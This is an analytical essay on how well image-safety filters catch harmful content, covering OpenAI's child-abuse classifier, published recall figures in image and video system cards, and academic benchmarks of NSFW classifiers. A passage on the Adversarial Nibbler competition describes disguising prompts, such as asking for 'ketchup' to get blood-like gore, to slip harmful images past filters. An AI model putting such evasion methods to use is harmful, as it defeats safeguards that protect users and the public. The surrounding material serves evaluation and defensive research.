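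Such documentation is new in this field. Companies have long detected known images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so detecting them requires a classifier. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, counted fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new material and complained that buyers could not learn how often any of them failed. Buyers often could not find out whether a product was trained on confirmed abuse images or only combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second approach can miss images where the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

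#### The offline evaluation

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US hotline for such reports, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. The developer can calculate absolute recall on a labelled set because the abusive images in it are known.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, drew attention to the results by race. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set reflects real-world material, abuse of Black children could be more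 likely to go undetected. They also note that US racial categories don't measure how people look, so the figures don't isolate skin tone as the cause.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST is a non-profit that makes open-source safety tools.

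As with plain and accidental requests, overall recall depends on the mix of abusive images that users upload, so the same classifier would have a different recall on a platform with a different mix.

Verification bias may also affect recall measured on past cases, because those cases include only images that a person or software found. ROOST makes a similar point about hotline statistics, which reflect how much abuse companies detect and report, not how much there is. If the images that nobody finds are also harder for a classifier to recognise, recall on past cases will overstate recall on all uploads.

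#### The online evaluation

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch "roughly the same number" of abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

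Neither statement gives the share of abusive uploads that the classifier catches. Suppose the older tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and find about 100. (Only the 48% comes from OpenAI.)

| | Older tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 10% | 19% |
| Recall if users uploaded 110 abusive images | 91% | 91% |
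| Recall if users uploaded 1,000 abusive images | 10% | 10% |

OpenAI's comparison would look the same in either case. Each tool's recall is the number of abusive images it caught divided by D, the unknown number of abusive images in the traffic. Dividing one recall by the other cancels D, so a company can compare two classifiers by reviewing only what they flagged. The ratio here is about 1, so the new classifier's recall is about as good as the older tool's, which is unknown.

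Two tools that find "roughly the same number" of abusive images may not find the same ones. If each found 100, including 20 that the other missed, the traffic would contain at least 120 abusive images, and neither tool's recall could exceed 83%. Comparing what two tools find can therefore set an upper limit on recall, but not a lower one, because both may have missed any number of other images.

Halving the number of flags is still a real gain, because people have to review flagged images, the work is distressing, and wrongly flagging an innocent family photo is serious. A company could also raise recall by lowering the threshold and using the saved time to review the extra flags.

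The comparison covers users' uploads, however, so it tests the classifier as a prompt filter. The older tool may be a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn, which OpenAI had previously described using alongside hash matching to check uploads. The new classifier has a signal for AI-generated material, and a company could also run it on generated pictures, but its results on uploads don't establish its recall on those pictures.

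#### Partners' figures and independent checks

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results, which Newsroom America lists together although they measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
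| SafetyKit, a content-moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of material |

The 72% and one-in-four figures do not necessarily conflict. The 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and a service may want more evidence before banning someone than a reviewer needs to confirm that an image is abusive. Both figures also depend on how common abusive images are on each service.

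Of the three figures, only SafetyKit's 90% addresses misses, and it applies to the cases SafetyKit knew about. If the company's own detectors found those cases, the figure is relative recall again.

The outside assessments are not fully independent of OpenAI. François, who co-wrote both articles on model cards, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its review tool, Coop. BOOM's *Google, OpenAI, and Allies Team Up to Tackle CSAM Using AI Technology* reported that OpenAI had also helped launch ROOST. These ties may partly explain the assessments' favourable tone, though Rodriguez and colleagues focused their article on the racial disparity and called on OpenAI to investigate it.

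Independent testing is difficult because possessing the images is a crime in most places. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a verified collection on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive only the results, broken down by type of material and by demographic group. This would make companies' recall figures comparable for the first time, but measuring recall on live traffic would still require someone to look at what the classifier passed.

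### What the law requires platforms to publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online services, except small ones, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break those indicators down by official EU language.

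Article 15 does not mention recall. It also doesn't define accuracy or error rate, so a platform can report a number based entirely on what its tools removed, such as the share of automated removals it reversed after users appealed. People appeal when a platform takes down their content, so this number reflects false alarms and leaves out harmful content that the tools missed.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, would not help much either. The filter in the running example is 98.99% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, because only one output in a thousand is harmful.

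A 2021 EU regulation that temporarily allowed messaging services to scan for child abuse material was more explicit, requiring providers to report "errors (false positives)". The rule reflects lawmakers' concern about innocent people's private messages. Yet François and colleagues argue that the lack of technical information about where such tools fail has halted several child-safety programmes in the EU.

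The reach of the Digital Services Act is also uncertain. It covers services that carry or host what their users provide, such as X, where Grok posted its pictures. A chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it fits that description less well.

Article 40 of the Act may be more useful to outsiders than the published reports. It allows vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and the Act's preamble lists data on the accuracy and testing of moderation algorithms as an example of what they can request. A researcher could in principle ask for a random sample of the content a filter passed, along with the filter's scores. The platform could object that releasing the sample would expose trade secrets or compromise security. Even with the sample, the researcher would have to label tens of thousands of items to find a handful of misses.

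## Published recall figures for image filters

The recall figures that companies and researchers publish for image filters come from fixed test sets, not samples of live traffic. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, but it changed the prompts or the measure from one image generator to the next, so a higher figure in a later system card does not mean that the filters improved.

### GPT-4o image generation (March 2025)

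OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-4o image generation on 25 March 2025. The tests used three sets of prompts. The first contained thousands of conversations from red teamers, outside testers who look for ways to make a system break its rules. The second contained thousands of synthetic conversations that OpenAI generated from its own policies. The third contained text prompts reflecting real-world scenarios across the safety categories. OpenAI wanted this set to be "representative of the actual distribution encountered in production".

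OpenAI scored each set twice, once with only the prompt and output filters running and once with the chat model also able to refuse. The score, called "not_unsafe", is the share of cases in which the system did not produce a forbidden image.

| Test set | Filters only | Filters and the chat model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' conversations | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Synthetic conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% |
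| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% |

The system did worst on the prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. With the filters alone, 7.1% of these cases ended in a forbidden image, compared with 4.5% of the red teamers' conversations. The chat model's refusals also helped least on these prompts, cutting the remaining failures by about 4%, compared with more than a third on the red teamers' set. This may be because many of the ordinary-use prompts looked harmless, so the model had little to refuse.

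It is tempting to read 92.9% as the filters' recall, but that is right only if every scored prompt would have produced a forbidden image with the filters switched off. If a share u of the prompts would have done so, recall is 1 − 0.071/u:

| Prompts that would yield a forbidden image without filters (u) | Recall of the filters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 64.5% |
| 10% | 29.0% |

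OpenAI does not give u. The company also used the set to measure over-refusal, so the set must include some permitted requests, but OpenAI may have scored those separately. If it did, u is probably nearer the top of the table. The addendum also omits the number of real-world prompts and any breakdown by type of harm. The prompts were text only, so the test did not cover edits to uploaded photos, one of the generator's main new abilities. Because the score combines the prompt filter with the output filter, knowing u would still not give the recall of the output filter alone.

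The addendum breaks down the two adversarial sets by type of harm. On the red teamers' examples, the filters scored 97.1% for erotic content (364 examples), 91.4% for violent, abusive or hateful images (1,266) and 99.9% for instructions for illicit activities (25). The last figure can't come from a simple count, since 25 examples can give 96% or 100% but nothing in between. Perhaps the company averaged several runs, or its automated grader gave fractional scores.

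### ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026)

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is more useful because it reports the output filter separately. The company ran 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images across all its safety categories. An AI grader set to high reasoning effort judged the resulting images, and the company took the consensus of ten judgements. It then counted how many of the images judged to break the rules had been caught by its output filter.

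The company ran the prompts in two modes. In one, called thinking mode, the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates an image. This mode produced so few forbidden images that the company ran the prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
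| Caught by the output filter | 598 | 357 |
| Missed by the output filter | 87 | 107 |
| Output filter's recall | 87.3% | 76.9% |

Adding the images that the prompt filter would have stopped raises recall to 96.1% and 87.5%.

The output filter's recall is between about 85% and 90% in standard mode and between 73% and 81% in thinking mode, allowing only for sampling error. The true range for thinking mode is somewhat wider, because repeated runs of one prompt tend to produce similar images. Even so, the ten-point gap between the modes is unlikely to be due to chance.

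The filter may do worse in thinking mode because OpenAI trains that model to respond to forbidden requests with safe pictures where it can. If this works most often for blatant requests, the harmful images left for the filter to catch are mainly borderline ones.

Grading errors could also produce the gap. If the grader wrongly labelled 1% of harmless images as harmful, and the output filter correctly passed all of them, then about 24 of the 685 images labelled harmful in standard mode would be harmless, compared with about 65 of the 464 in thinking mode. The thinking-mode number is higher because the grader had far more harmless images to judge. Without those images, recall would be 90.5% in standard mode and 89.6% in thinking mode, almost closing the gap. Taking a consensus of ten judgements removes random errors, but if the grader consistently misapplies part of the policy, it will probably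 do so all ten times.

Errors in the other direction would make recall look too high. The grader and the filter are both OpenAI models that reason about OpenAI's policies. If both miss the same kinds of image, those images are never counted among the 685, and the 87.3% is relative recall, as defined in the previous section. A comparison with human labels would help show which kind of error is more common, but the card doesn't include one.

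It also leaves out the output filter's false-alarm rate. The grader rated 2,427 of the test's standard-mode images harmless, so the company could have counted how many of them the filter flagged.

The card also reports that 99.2% of the images in thinking mode were "safe output". This figure includes every image that was harmless to begin with, and it reflects the effect of the prompt filter as well as the output filter. Without any filters, it would have been 93.3%. A system can therefore score above 99% on this measure while its output filter misses nearly a quarter of the forbidden images.

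For biological risks, such as an infographic that helps a novice make a toxin, OpenAI tested the filter on 772 images. It says recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems but does not give either number.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026)

For Images 2.5, OpenAI stopped reporting the output filter on its own. It tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and sorted the results into three columns:

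- Safe Generation: the prompt produced a harmless image.
- Unsafe Generation Blocked: the moderation stack stopped the request, and the user would have seen no image.
- Unsafe Generation Presented: a forbidden image got past every layer.

The proportion of unsafe generations that the stack stopped is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and presented shares. For Sunburst, that is 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%. The table shows this proportion for each type of harm and for the older Images 2.0, which the company ran on the same prompts.

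| Type of harm | Blocked (Sunburst) | Presented (Sunburst) | Share stopped (Sunburst) | Share stopped (Images 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96.3% | 90.1% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
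| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% | 89.6% |
| Other | 23.9% | 1.64% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| All prompts | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% | 93.4% |

Flare's overall figure is 93.2%. The differences between the models are small, and OpenAI notes that no difference in the share of unsafe images presented was statistically significant.

Some of these percentages rest on very few images. The company doesn't publish the sample sizes, but the percentages limit what they could be. The smallest set of prompts that fits all the wrongdoing results is 245, of which 25 ended in a block and 7 in a forbidden image. The 78% would then be 25 out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 89%. For extremism, the smallest possible set is 39 prompts, so the 100% may mean that the stack stopped six out of six, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%. The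 same method gives 172 out of 173 for sexual content, so that figure is more precise.

The middle column's name, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", is also misleading. The column includes prompts that the stack refused before any image existed, and nobody can know whether those images would have broken the rules. Each needless block counts as a success and inflates the result. The overall figure is fairly robust because blocks outnumber misses by twenty to one. If half of Sunburst's blocks were needless, the share stopped would fall from 95% to 91%. The wrongdoing figure is less robust, and would drop to 68% if 10 of the 25 blocks were needless.

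The 95% describes the whole stack, so it isn't comparable with the output filter's 87.3% in the April card. Whole-stack results also vary between tests. Images 2.0 let through forbidden images for about 0.9% of the prompts in its own card and 1.6% in the September card.

### Video

OpenAI has tested its Sora video generators in a similar way. For OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), red teamers supplied thousands of adversarial prompts. The company ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, meaning one that tries to comply with every request, and graded the videos. It then tested whether its filters, which scan the frames, captions and audio transcripts, blocked the forbidden videos and passed the harmless ones. The card therefore gives both recall and the false-alarm rate (as its complement):

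| Type of content | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These recall figures are all higher than the 87.3% for still images. The helpful-only model probably accounts for some of the difference, because it fulfils blatant requests that a product's own model might refuse or soften, and blatant videos should be the easiest to catch. Recall was highest with the helpful-only model, lower in Images 2.0's standard mode and lowest in thinking mode, where the model itself avoids the most harm. This pattern is only suggestive because the products and graders differed, but it is consistent with the idea that a filter's measured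 recall is higher when earlier safeguards stop less harmful content.

In OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the first Sora model, some of the test prompts came from real users. More than 300 artists and other early testers had made over 500,000 requests, and the company combined examples of these with red teamers' prompts and synthetic ones. For nudity and suggestive content, the input checks stopped 97.25% of about 200 violating samples, and adding output checks raised this to 97.59%, a gain of roughly one sample. The company didn't report results for the early users' prompts separately, so this test doesn't measure recall in everyday use alone. For a filter against deceptive election content, it reported 98.23% recall and 88.80% precision on about 500 synthetic prompts.

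### Google and xAI

Google has published recall for ShieldGemma 2, a filter it gives away, but its documentation for its own image generator does not give a recall figure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists "safety filtering" among the product's safeguards and also omits the share of outputs that break the rules. For more on safety, it refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which reports automated results as changes relative to an older model. One of these results concerns text written in response to images, which is a different task from checking generated pictures.

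xAI does not appear to have published any recall figure for Grok's image filters. Outsiders have assessed Grok's outputs instead. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok produced harmful content even with its "Kids Mode" switched on. As with the images on X, such findings can't be converted into recall.

### Tests of filters that outsiders can run

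*ShieldGemma 2* gives results on about 500 synthetic images for each of three policies. The table adds the false-alarm rates that these results imply.

| Policy | Recall | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89.7% | 87.6% | 8% |
| Dangerous content | 91.9% | 95.6% | 9% |
| Violence and gore | 90.4% | 80.3% | 10% |

The filter misses about one harmful image in ten, even while flagging about one harmless image in eleven. Few services could accept so many false alarms, but raising the threshold to reduce them would also lower recall. Recall means little by itself. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model tested for comparison, caught 100% of the violent images, but its precision of 40.2% implies that it also flagged about 70% of the harmless ones.

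These results probably overstate how well ShieldGemma 2 performs, because the process that generated the test images also generated part of its training data. The developers also tested it on 603 images from UnsafeBench, which they relabelled to match their own policies. Its F1 for sexual content was 64.2% on those images, compared with 88.6% on the synthetic set. Part of that drop could come from a difference in the share of harmful images, which affects F1. For dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 had perfect recall while two other models had 80%, but relabelling had left few harmful images in that category, and 80% recall is possible with as few as five harmful images.

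A comparison in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used human labels. Two annotators judged 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then measured how often three classifiers gave the same verdict:

- Stable Diffusion's safety checker: 59.0%
- the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, an earlier research project: 73.5%
- OpenAI's moderation API: 89.2%

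These figures measure how often the filters agreed with the annotators, not their recall. The moderation API disagreed with the annotators on about 43 of the 400 images. If 200 of the images were unsafe, the API's recall would be 78.5% if all 43 disagreements were misses and 100% if they were all false alarms. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion's checker gives a range of 18% to 100%.

Another experiment in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* comes closer to measuring recall. The researchers put a different filter, an open detector of "not safe for work" images, behind several image generators and used the moderation API to judge what got through. On one set of openly harmful prompts, the average unsafe score of Bagel, a model from ByteDance, fell from 0.473 to 0.267. If that score is the share of images the API judged unsafe, the filter stopped about 44% of the unsafe images. The prompts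 covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as well as sexual ones, so the filter may have missed many because its developers never meant it to detect them.

### Adversarial Nibbler and differences by type of harm

The clearest older evidence that recall depends on the type of harm comes from a 2023 public competition described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Participants were asked to find prompts that looked safe but led image generators to produce harmful pictures, for example by requesting "red paint" or "ketchup" to get something that looked like blood. They submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs, and five trained raters judged each pair. The researchers then ran seven proprietary image classifiers and counted an image as flagged if any of them gave it a probability of harm above 50%.

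Across all the images, the classifiers together caught about 86% of those that most raters hadn't judged safe, with a false-alarm rate of about 13%. The average hides large differences:

| Type of harm in the image | Images | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 805 | 99.5% |
| Violent or graphic | 259 | 58.8% |
| Other | 96 | 32.5% |
| Hate | 12 | 30.0% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 23.5% |

The bottom two rows contain too few images to conclude much from, but the gap between sexual and violent images is far too large to be due to chance. Quaye and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion's checker on the same set, and it caught only 40% of the unsafe images overall. The checker focuses on sexual content, which explains some of its misses.

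These classifiers and generators are several years old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. The pattern of higher recall for sexual content has partly persisted. In OpenAI's September 2026 results, the stack stopped 99.4% of unsafe generations for sexual content and 78% for wrongdoing, though violence was no longer far behind sexual content. ShieldGemma 2 is an exception, with slightly lower recall for sexual content than for its other two policies. Sora 2 is another, since it did best on self-harm.

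Nudity is usually visible in the picture itself, and developers have worked on detecting it for longer than on most other harms. Whether a diagram helps somebody commit a crime can depend on small text and whether the instructions would work. *ShieldGemma 2* lists a related limitation: its developers did not design it for images in which overlaid text makes harmless-looking visuals harmful. As image generators get better at rendering dense text, more of the harm may take this form.

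### Would recall be higher or lower in everyday use?

In its September card, OpenAI warns that its numbers are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". Read literally, this warning is about prevalence, not recall. In the April card, OpenAI also says that the prompts "don't reflect expected outputs from a general sample of user queries". That caveat could apply to recall too, which would change if the harmful images that ordinary requests produce are easier or harder to recognise than those in the test.

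Everyday harmful requests may well be easier for filters to catch than test prompts. People who ask plainly for forbidden material often want sexual images, as the requests to unmoderated photo editors suggested, and filters tend to do well on those. With the Images 2.5 figures, the filter would stop about 95% of unsafe generations if 80% were sexual and 20% involved wrongdoing, but 82% if the proportions were reversed. Test designers also look for weak spots, which someone who simply types what they want is less likely to hit.

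That last argument is weaker for output filters than for prompt filters. Disguised wording can fool a filter that reads the request, but a filter that checks only the picture isn't given the wording. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, the image classifiers caught 98.9% of the harmful images from prompts that used coded language, and 88.4% of those from prompts where raters could identify no concrete attack. For prompts that swapped in something visually similar, such as ketchup for blood, recall was 75.7%. The type of harm probably explains much of that lower figure, since the look-alike prompts tended to produce gore. But Quaye and colleagues' results don't suggest that disguising a request generally makes the picture harder to classify, so removing the disguise may not raise recall much.

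Recall may also be lower in everyday use. The earlier layers can do little about accidental outputs, so a figure for the whole stack, such as 95%, would overstate the protection against them. Developers can tune filters on the kinds of attack their red teamers find, but an ordinary user may produce a kind of harmful image that nobody thought to test.

The GPT-4o results are the only direct comparison between adversarial and realistic prompts, and they suggest that recall is lower on realistic prompts. The system let through more forbidden images on the real-world scenarios than on either adversarial set. This is weak evidence, because the real-world scenarios may have included a higher share of prompts that would have produced a forbidden image without filters. In that case, recall could have been as good on those scenarios, or better.

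Recall for plainly requested sexual images is probably close to the test results, at least when the system generates them from text alone. I would not assume the same for accidental outputs or less visible harms.

OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing u, the share of its real-world scenarios that produce a forbidden image with the filters off. Neither of its 2026 image cards reports a test on such scenarios.

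## Distribution shift from training images to users' photos

Most of the recall figures in the previous section are for images generated from text alone. Many people instead upload a photo and ask for a change, such as better lighting or a different background. The output filter then checks what is largely a real photograph, perhaps of a child in a bath or a friend on a beach. The filter's developers may have trained and tested it on very different images, a mismatch that researchers call distribution shift.

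### Changes in appearance, prevalence and the rule

A filter trained on sharp web photos may have to judge images that look different, such as blurred phone pictures or images in the style of an oil painting. Its recall and false-alarm rate can each rise or fall on these images, and its precision changes as they do.

Harmful images can also become rarer or more common. If they are otherwise the same kind of image, this changes the filter's precision but not its recall.

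Finally, the service's rule may differ from the one that the labellers applied to the test images. The filter gives every image the same score as before, yet its recall and precision both change, because different images now count as harmful. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 photos and flags 30 of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Photos | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nude people | 20 | 19 |
| People in bikinis | 80 | 8 |
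| Everything else | 900 | 3 |

If the rule bans only nudity, the filter's 30 flags give it 95% recall and 63% precision. If the rule also bans bikinis, the same 30 flags give it 27% recall and 90% precision. A similar drop in recall could have happened at X in January 2026, when it banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, because a nudity filter that worked well under the old rule would have had poor recall under the new one.

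In practice these changes tend to come together, which makes it hard to say why a filter does worse in a new setting.

### Web images and generated images

UnsafeBench is the best-known test of how a change in appearance affects image filters. Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. They labelled 12,932 images and discarded those they couldn't judge, which left 10,146 covering 11 categories of harm. The labellers agreed only moderately, so some of the filters' apparent errors may be labelling errors.

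For sexual content, the classifiers had these F1 scores:

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Training data explains part of the pattern. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained only on real images, and both did worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and did worse on real ones. MultiHeaded's result is more worrying for photo editing, because a filter trained mainly on synthetic images, which AI companies can make cheaply, may do worse on a real photo that a model has only slightly altered.

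The F1 scores don't show how many more harmful images each filter missed. Qu and colleagues give separate error rates only for hateful images, and only for two classifiers. GPT-4V had a recall of 85.6% and a false-alarm rate of 42.5%. Q16, a CLIP-based classifier that detects "morally negative" images, had a recall of 69.4% and a false-alarm rate of 16.6%. Q16 missed about twice as many hateful images but had a higher F1 (0.533 against 0.423) because it raised far fewer false alarms. Both classifiers missed 58 of the hateful images, and the undetected images included tattooed swastikas.

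*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports recall for nudity directly. It tested NudeNet and Q16 on three sources of images:

| Source of images | NudeNet recall | NudeNet precision | Q16 recall | Q16 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own dataset | 49.9% | 99.0% | 38.7% | 69.2% |
| Web images from LAION | 51.1% | 98.7% | 23.3% | 87.5% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion | 56.9% | 99.6% | 5.8% | 88.4% |

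NudeNet missed about half the nude images even in its own dataset, so distribution shift can't be the main reason for its misses. Its recall was also slightly higher on generated images, although its F1 was lower on them in UnsafeBench. The category "generated images" is evidently too broad to predict whether recall will rise or fall.

Q16 is a poor choice for detecting nudity, and Qu and colleagues didn't count sexual content among the harms it covers. When the images' appearance changed, its recall fell from 38.7% to 5.8% but its precision rose from 69.2% to 88.4%, so an operator who reviewed only the flagged images would have thought the filter had improved. The figures imply that its false-alarm rate also fell, from about 17% to under 1%, which means it flagged fewer images both with and without nudity.

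Qu and colleagues looked for causes in the misclassified images and noticed two features of AI-generated pictures, artistic styles and grids of several small images. To test whether these features mattered, they took unsafe web images that the classifiers had flagged correctly and used Stable Diffusion to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths. They also rearranged each image into grids of three sizes. After they removed cases where the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Recall, the share of these unsafe images that the classifiers caught, generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. The sample is small, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether an oil painting of an unsafe scene is still unsafe.

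Harmless details elsewhere in an image can also affect whether a filter catches sexual content. Xie, Xie and colleagues varied such details in synthetic sexual images, for example by placing a nude person among clothed people. Classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of these images (*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, 2026).

*VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that images often lose resolution as people send them over networks, and that the harmful part may be a small detail outside the main subject. The paper's moderation system therefore sharpens each image and zooms in on parts of it before assessing it. Some filters may also miss more harmful content in photos than in drawings. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard missed nudity in photos of people more often than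 the other language models tested, but they did better on cartoons.

### False alarms on ordinary photos of people

The most detailed evidence on harmless photos comes from *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* by Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024). They ran three classifiers for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images on two collections of everyday photos of people, MSCOCO and Google Conceptual Captions, and on a control set without people. They treated every image as safe, so any flag counted as a false alarm.

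| Classifier | No people (11,685 images) | MSCOCO (11,628) | Conceptual Captions (11,106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, a conventional neural network | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| CLIP-classifier, trained on part of LAION-5B | 0.009% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

(The paper prints 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on the images without people, but 10 flags in 11,685 images is 0.09%.)

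CLIP-classifier flagged one image in the control set and 834 in Conceptual Captions. The presence of people explains at most part of this difference, because MSCOCO also shows people and its rate was less than a third of that for Conceptual Captions. Conceptual Captions came from the open web with looser selection, and Leu and colleagues suggest that it contains more images resembling NSFW material. Some of the flagged images might therefore break a strict rule.

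In the running example of a million outputs, a false-alarm rate of 7.5% would produce about 75,000 false alarms instead of 9,990. Only about 1% of the blocked outputs would be harmful.

The errors were mostly on pictures of women. On Conceptual Captions, CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. On MSCOCO the gap was 4.3 points. Many of the flagged pictures showed women playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Large gaps are not inevitable, since Stable Diffusion's checker had a gap of only 1.4 points on Conceptual Captions and almost none on MSCOCO.

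The results by age matter more for family albums. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15, while the other two classifiers flagged 1.1% and 1.2%. Many of these pictures showed babies in diapers or without clothes. All three also flagged people with lighter skin more often, although the sample contained about eight times as many of them as people with darker skin.

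Leu and colleagues then mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the classifiers' decisions. CLIP-classifier relied heavily on women's faces, even in a picture where a man beside the woman showed much more skin. Stable Diffusion's checker reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

The audit did not measure misses, because Leu and colleagues had no reliably labelled set of NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material. A classifier that relies on women's faces might miss nude pictures of men or of people whose faces don't show, but an audit of safe images can't test this.

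### How false alarms can lead to misses

False alarms on ordinary photos can lower recall indirectly. If a filter blocks too many holiday pictures, the simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, which also makes the filter miss more harmful content.

As a simple model of this effect, suppose that a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on its test set, and that the scores of harmful and harmless images follow two bell curves of equal width. In use, harmless images score higher because more of them show skin, so the false-alarm rate rises to 7.5%. Recall stays at 90% because the scores of harmful images don't change.

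On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 7.5% lie more than 1.44 above it. The harmless scores have therefore moved up by 0.89 standard deviations, and the operator must raise the threshold by the same amount to restore a 1% false-alarm rate. The old threshold was 1.28 standard deviations below the mean of the harmful scores, which gave 90% recall. The new one is 0.39 below it, so recall drops to 65%. In the running example, misses would rise from 100 to about 350, even though the harmful images had not changed.

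The 65% is only an illustration, because real scores rarely follow such neat curves. In tests reported in *Advancing Content Moderation*, OpenAI's moderation model showed the same trade-off on sketches of nudity, raising no false alarms but missing many of the explicit images.

Operators probably feel more pressure to raise the threshold than to lower it, because users are more likely to complain about blocked photos than about misses. An operator can avoid the trade-off by retraining the filter on more ordinary photos so that it learns to give them lower scores, but raising the threshold is quicker and cheaper.

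### Beach photos, wounds and works of art

Whether a flag on a personal photo is a false alarm often depends on the policy being applied. *SafeVision* (2025) includes a policy whose "Sexy" category covers kissing, thin swimsuits such as micro bikinis, and naked bathers in clear water. Many beach photos would be correctly flagged under that policy, but flagging them would be a false alarm under a rule that bans only nudity.

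Pictures of swimwear can get very high NSFW scores. *Large image datasets* (2020) lists an average score of 0.86, out of a maximum of 1, for the training pictures labelled "bikini, two-piece" in ImageNet, a standard photo collection for training image classifiers. With an average that high, more than half of those pictures must have scored above 0.7.

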